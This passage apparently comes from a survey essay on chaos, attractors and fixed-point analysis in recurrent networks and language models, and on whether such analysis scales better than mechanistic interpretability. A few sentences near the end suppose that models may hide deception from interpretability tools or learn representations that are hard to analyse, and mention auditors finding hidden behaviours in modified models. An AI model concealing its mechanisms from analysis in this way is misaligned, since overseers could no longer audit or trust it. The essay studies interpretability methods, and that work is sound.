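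Each frozen system has an attractor in the strict sense, but the running network never reaches the current attractor. Hannagan notes that the one-tick lag results largely from the strong contraction, which brings the state close to its target in a single update. The contraction also implies that the state carries little from tick to tick, and that most of what accumulates must be in the memory, which the analysis holds fixed.

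The moving fixed point explains a wave of activity that the network's designers had reported, because the neurons peak in the order in which the fixed point passes through them. It explains less about the classification. About 77 per cent of its squared motion was the same for all images, and much of the information about the class was present before the recurrence began. A simple classifier could identify the class, out of 50, with 82 per cent accuracy from the first fixed point, compared with 75 per cent from the averaged image features that the network receives.

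### Models that read their own output

The cleanest study of a language model's own feedback changes how the feedback works. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, replaced the chosen word by an average of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

$$F(x) = \sum_t p_t(x)\,e_t, \qquad p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(z(x)/T\right).$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector for token $t$, $z(x)$ holds the model's scores for the next token, and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how evenly the probability spreads across tokens. The prompt stays fixed, and each output replaces the last one instead of being added to the text. This makes the system autonomous, with a state of only 896 numbers in the smallest model, so "chaos" and "attractor" can apply in their strict senses.

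Jones tested fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Changing the temperature, or adding a fixed steering vector to the activations of a middle layer, moved the loops between repeating text and chaos. For the smallest model, computer-assisted proofs show that attracting periodic orbits exist. The label "chaotic" is less certain because it rests on runs of limited length. When Jones continued 192 loops labeled chaotic for 100,000 steps, 49 settled into a repeating orbit.

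The derivative of the loop shows where chaos can come from. For a model that uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, it is

$$DF = \frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the network and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token vectors under the next-token probabilities. If one token has nearly all the probability, $\Sigma_p$ almost vanishes and the loop contracts. If the temperature is very high, $1/T$ is small and the loop contracts again. Between these extremes, several tokens compete, and a small change of state can shift probability from one to another. In the smallest model, the competition factor stretched disturbances about 13 times as much per step in chaotic loops as in nearly unsteered loops at the same temperature, while the network's own factor hardly changed. This explains why the loop is chaotic but not what the model computes, and Jones stresses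 that ordinary generation, with sampled words and a growing text, is a different system.

Ordinary generation behaves less like textbook chaos. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly altered the vectors of a prompt and compared the reasoning that a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote from each version. The model always chose its most probable token. Typically, both runs produced the same tokens for a while, and the difference between their activations shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs separated abruptly. Exponential curves fitted this pattern poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also recorded the number of tokens before the first difference.

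A strict Lyapunov exponent describes differences too small to change a token, so it would miss the jump. The nearest precedent may be what Clark calls "stable chaos" in spiking networks, which recover from infinitesimal disturbances but not from the removal of a single spike. Jaca and colleagues also found that the attention and feedforward parts of each layer can stretch disturbances, but this does not establish chaos. In Jones's loops, the greatest possible stretch in a single step exceeded 1 at every setting, including the periodic ones. This can happen without chaos because successive steps stretch different directions. Jones had to multiply the Jacobians of 16 consecutive steps before the bound was correct in 22 of 24 cases.

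When applied to whole texts, "attractor" is a metaphor for a cluster of texts with similar numerical representations. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini back to it for 30 rounds and inserted other text along the way. Inserting about 40 tokens was enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster from an undisturbed twin. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters 35 per cent of the time, because the model samples its words at random. Lasting changes depended on how much of the transcript the model could still read. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 36 per cent of runs stayed out of their original cluster after an insertion of 400 tokens. With the full history, the share reached 75 to 80 per cent at 1,500 tokens. Much of the memory in such a loop is therefore in the transcript.

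Activations also show little sign of settling while a model writes out its reasoning. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, followed the final-layer activations of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that successive steps tended to point in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.4. He interprets this as an oscillation inherent in transformers. A simpler explanation may be that each token brings its own activation pattern, since steps between unrelated random points would have an average cosine of −0.5.

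### The cost of a Lyapunov spectrum

Of these systems, only the Mamba models reading a given text have a shortcut to the full Lyapunov spectrum of $N$ exponents. The method that Engelken and colleagues used stores $N^2$ numbers for its $N$ tangent vectors, and each re-orthonormalisation, which restores the right angles between them, takes about $N^3$ operations. The table assumes eight bytes per number and a machine speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second.

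| Size of state, $N$ | Memory for the vectors | Operations per re-orthonormalisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 megabytes | $10^9$ | 1 microsecond |
| 4,096 (Continuous Thought Machine) | 134 megabytes | $7\times10^{10}$ | 0.07 milliseconds |
| 49,664 (a Sudoku model of Lai and colleagues) | 20 gigabytes | $1.2\times10^{14}$ | 0.12 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 8 terabytes | $10^{18}$ | 17 minutes |

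A looped model with 1,000 activations at each of 1,000 positions has a state of a million numbers. Averaging over 1,000 re-orthonormalisations would take a millisecond for a network of 1,000 units but more than 11 days for the looped model. The model would also have to carry each of the million vectors forward separately at every step.

Computing a partial spectrum takes much less memory and compute. Following only the $k$ fastest-growing directions requires storing $Nk$ numbers and performing about $Nk^2$ operations per re-orthonormalisation. With $k = 100$ and a million state variables, that is 0.8 gigabytes and $10^{10}$ operations. This yields the 100 largest exponents, which also give the attractor dimension if their running sum turns negative. If the sum stays positive, they show only that the dimension is at least 100.

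The required $k$ therefore depends on how chaotic the system is. The random network of a million units at $g = 1.1$ has a dimension of roughly 460, so 500 vectors would probably be enough. A strongly coupled network of that size may have a dimension near 100,000. Following that many vectors would take 800 gigabytes of memory and $10^{16}$ operations each time, which is possible on a large cluster but hard to repeat for many inputs.

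Most studies of large models have computed less than this. Jones followed a single neighbouring trajectory, which gives only the largest exponent. Hannagan and Jaca and colleagues used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix without storing the matrix. This method finds the largest eigenvalue or stretching factor of one Jacobian, neither of which is a Lyapunov exponent.

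Computing a partial spectrum also gives the vectors, which may be more useful than the rates. In a looped model, one could add the fastest-growing direction to the state, decode the result, and see which part of the answer changes.

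## Does dynamical analysis share the scaling problem of mechanistic interpretability?

A large computer can find the directions in which a language model's state is most sensitive, but someone still has to work out what they mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a trained network through its internal parts and their interactions, have to do the same for many more parts. They worry that this work grows faster than their ability to do it. Whether dynamical analysis avoids the problem depends on what grows with the size of the network.

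### What grows with the model

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it. To gain this understanding, a researcher splits the network into parts, describes what each part does, and tests the descriptions.

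The obvious parts to study are neurons and attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Sharkey and colleagues report that both often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They then look for a circuit, the set of features and connections that produces a given behaviour.

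The number of candidate connections grows faster than the number of parts. If any part can influence any later one, 1,000 parts have about 500,000 candidate connections, and a million parts have 500 billion. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual method runs one experiment per candidate connection, and that the main alternative needs one adjustable number for each. Building the parts also takes a lot of computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that training one kind of substitute network for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on graphics processors. Tools that need less computation, such as simple classifiers that detect a concept in the activations, reveal much less.

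Human labour is another limit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "interpretability labor bottleneck" the field's most pressing challenge, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes manual analysis of attention heads as infeasible in models with more than 70 billion parameters.

Many behaviours remain unexplained even after all this work. Barez and colleagues point out that it is hard to measure how much a simplified account leaves out, because that would require understanding the network it simplifies. Substitute networks can also reproduce the original network's activity through circuits that the original lacks, a risk they share with models fitted to brain recordings. Finding no mechanism for deception in the substitute therefore does not establish that the original has none.

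### Reading single neurons

Work from 2026 has weakened the case for substitutes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and used them to trace circuits directly. In October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job in the open model Qwen3-32B. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A project Cammarata started in 2023 rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

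Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some support from a different measurement. It looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

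Even when a network's parts are legible, there are still many of them. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size, but where a small model had one neuron for cars, a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the specialised blocks of one large model. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

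In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the 270-million-parameter model to 21.5 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The test is somewhat stricter for large models, whose loss is already lower, yet active neurons increased only twentyfold while parameters increased a hundredfold.

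If each neuron took a minute to read, one person would need more than two working years to read those active on a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. Each neuron needs describing only once, so describing all of them, about 1.3 million, would take 11 working years, not including the connections between them. Average loss can also rise only slightly when a rare behaviour disappears, and that behaviour may be the one that matters.

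But the difficulty of finding a circuit does not depend only on model size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared two families of models on three known circuits. Disrupting the circuit that completes repeated patterns took 22 ablations (disabled heads) in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, but only 6 in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. Venkatesh attributes this to Qwen2.5's design, in which groups of heads share some components, though the families also differ in their training data. Even when disabling one head breaks a circuit, finding that head does not by itself give a short explanation of the circuit. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, a head in the first layer was critical for both recalling facts and identifying names, so it may do general processing that everything later relies on.

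### The case for a shared problem

The argument that dynamical analysis has the same problem can be put as follows:

1. An explanation must be small enough for someone to grasp.
2. The number of fixed points, attractors and transitions in an explanation grows with the network's tasks and the variety of its inputs.
3. Large language models face open-ended tasks and inputs.
4. A dynamical explanation of a large language model would therefore be too big to grasp.

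In Sussillo and Barak's memory task, the number of fixed points can grow exponentially with the number of bits stored. A network that stores $K$ independent bits needs $2^K$ stable fixed points. If each bit works like a separate switch, with an unstable point between its two stable ones, the network has $3^K$ fixed points in total, which is 27 for three bits and about 3.5 billion for 20.

Nobody needs to read such a list, because "20 copies of one switch" describes it completely. The first premise therefore limits the length of the description, not the number of objects. But the short description has to be true, and real networks can deviate from it. For example, Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network had more saddles with one unstable direction than three separate switches would.

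### Motifs that serve several tasks

The best evidence that the number of dynamical objects need not grow with the number of tasks comes from Driscoll and colleagues. They trained each network on 15 related tasks, with three networks for each of 48 combinations of size, response function and other settings. Some tasks required the network to report a remembered direction, some the opposite direction, and others a category or a comparison. An extra input specified which task to perform.

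Driscoll and colleagues found recurring pieces of dynamics they call dynamical motifs. One ring attractor stored the direction in several memory tasks, and two category tasks shared a pair of stable points. To test for sharing, they again changed the input in small steps, this time from one task to another. They counted a fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly, and took a sudden jump as a sign of separate motifs. Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the reuse.

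Interventions support this account. Disabling one group of units damaged only the tasks with a delayed response, because the ring no longer rotated towards the readout. Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks of 256 units on two tasks, one that required memory and one that required the opposite response. They then trained the networks on a task that combined the two, allowing only the 256 weights of the new task input to change. These networks learned it about as fast as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not learned the opposite response were slower, and untrained ones were slower still or failed.

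If each task combines one motif for processing a stimulus, one for memory and one for the response, then 30 motifs, 10 of each kind, could cover 1,000 tasks. However, the 15 tasks were designed to draw on a common set of subtasks, and three of them still had a stage whose motif no other task shared. We don't know whether writing code, translating and giving legal advice have as much in common.

The analysis also grows with the number of tasks. Fifteen tasks make 105 pairs to compare, and 1,000 would make nearly 500,000. At each step, Driscoll and colleagues followed only the fixed point nearest to the network's state, while sometimes hundreds of others moved around it.

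Networks can also reuse a motif by combining several copies of it. When Torre and colleagues trained networks to imitate a system that switches among three hidden states in any order, the networks combined three copies of the same noise-driven orbit. If each pair of states needs its own copy, ten states would require 45 copies. A person could still understand the explanation, since it consists of one motif and a rule for combining the copies.

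The premise about open-ended inputs is stronger. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) replied to the neuron results that people wanted interpretability because models can do new things in situations nobody anticipated. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that fixed points may not capture responses to continuously changing input. Open-ended input is less of a problem for a narrow question. The line attractor for sentiment covers any review, but only because it tracks one variable and leaves out everything else in the text.

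### What recurs across networks

The opposite argument also has three premises:

1. Mean-field quantities, the density of Lyapunov exponents and the arrangement of fixed points do not multiply as units are added.
2. They recur across networks with different weights.
3. Researchers can therefore learn them from small networks and apply them to large ones.

In random networks, mean-field quantities and the density of Lyapunov exponents stay the same as units are added. But the number of unstable directions grows in proportion to the number of units, so a summary of the same length covers more and more of them.

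Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested whether similar dynamics recur across trained networks. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with 30 random starts for every combination of four types of recurrent unit, two activation functions, three sizes from 64 to 256 units and four strengths of a penalty on large weights.

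They first compared the shapes of the networks' activity by looking for a linear transformation that aligns two sets of trajectories. The networks grouped by type of unit. In some cases, a trained network resembled an untrained one of its own type more than a trained one of another type.

They then reduced each three-bit memory network to a graph whose nodes were the fixed points and whose links gave the chance of moving from one to another, estimated from 100 runs started near each point. The graphs were very similar across all types of network. On a sine-wave task, every type had a fixed point inside each orbit, and the rotation around it matched the required frequency, apart from small but systematic differences.

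This is good evidence that the arrangement of fixed points can depend more on the task than on the network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded the memory networks with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than 10 per cent of them, which makes the agreement look slightly better than it was. The networks' sizes also span only a factor of four. Networks don't always agree in this way, since those described earlier that learned to classify users' intentions or compute a logical AND arrived at different arrangements.

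### Few quantities, but about what?

A quantity that stays the same as networks grow may reveal nothing about what they do. This was the objection to mean-field theory, and the comparison of activity shapes shows that the same problem can arise with trained networks. If trained and untrained networks look alike on a measure, it mostly reflects their architecture.

One reply, as before, is that mean-field theory gives a minimal-model explanation of what a whole class of networks can do. Another is that the arrangement of fixed points does describe function, since the stable fixed points of the three-bit network are its memories.

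That second reply works, but it weakens the case that dynamical analysis escapes the scaling problem. The arrangement stays the same when units are added, but it grows with the task. Among the quantities discussed here, only those that don't take the task into account stay few, and the number needed to explain the network's performance grows with the task. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because an account of a network that remembers more things has to mention more things. Dynamical analysis can still avoid growth that comes only from using more units for the same task.

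### How a network remembers an open bracket

Suppose a network must track, at each character of a text, whether a bracket is open. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked brackets. A mechanistic study would look for such a neuron, find the weights that switch it on and off, and check that silencing it stops the network from closing the bracket. It could also show whether the network distinguishes a real bracket from one in a sad-face emoticon.

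A dynamical study would fix the input at an ordinary character and look for resting states. One network might have two stable states, "open" and "closed", with a saddle between them. This network would remember an open bracket through any length of text that does not push its state past the saddle. Another might have a single resting state and a slow direction along which activity decays by 1 per cent with each character, leaving 37 per cent of the signal after 100 characters and less than 1 per cent after 500. On short texts, both networks could have a neuron that is active inside brackets. The dynamical study predicts that the second network will fail on long texts, and roughly at what length.

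The work grows differently in the two studies:

| What increases | Reading the parts | Following the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Units | More neurons to search, and candidate connections grow with the square of their number | The same two resting states if the solution is the same, but a Jacobian that grows with the square of the number of units |
| Kinds and depth of brackets | More neurons and circuits to describe | Up to 364 resting states for three kinds nested five deep, or far fewer objects if each level has its own memory |
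| Length of text | More activations to examine, and for attention, more pairs of tokens | No extra work for a steady input, but a new Jacobian for every token of real text |

The dynamical study also needs a state that holds the memory. An ordinary transformer may have no "open" resting state, because it can use attention to find the open bracket again at every step. While it writes, its state is the whole text so far, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* notes that this state keeps growing and never returns to an earlier value.

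Mamba keeps a state, but the signal stored in each layer can only decay as the model reads, so no layer can hold a bracket in a stable "open" state of its own. If every ordinary token has a step size of 0.001 and the decay constant is 1, about 37 per cent of the signal survives 1,000 tokens. The model should then become less reliable over long distances, unless later layers amplify what remains. Barez and colleagues list how such models store and update information as a question that work on transformers has not addressed. The two methods complement each other here, since researchers can use the decay rates to predict how long a memory lasts and examine the neurons to find out what it is about.

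### What automation changes

AI systems can already do much of the work of interpreting neurons. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Another model used these descriptions to predict, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a passage would activate a given neuron. This test was easy because the comparison was with random text, and a neuron for Colorado is much harder to tell from one for Utah than from one for cooking. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron.

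Such descriptions are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

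Fixed-point searches were automatic from the start, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues automated the comparison of thousands of networks in 2019. The harder steps have been choosing which fixed points matter and working out what they do. AI can also help with theory, as it did with the Lyapunov spectrum of random networks, though Clark still had to look for a derivation that was easier to follow.

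Automation therefore greatly reduces the labour, but an explanation must still be correct. The language model that searched for models of a simulated fish's brain found one that predicted familiar activity very well but had the wrong connections. Barez and colleagues add that capable models might learn to represent information in ways that are hard to analyse.

Automation may also mean that no person has to grasp the whole explanation. Sharkey and colleagues count knowledge of mechanisms as understanding if it leads to correct predictions or control. An AI system could store 1.3 million neuron descriptions, or thousands of motifs, and answer questions about them. People could check its answers by intervening, for example by pushing the state from "closed" to "open" and seeing whether the model writes a closing bracket. Each check takes only a few runs of the model, however long the explanation,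 but the number of checks grows with the number of behaviours people care about.
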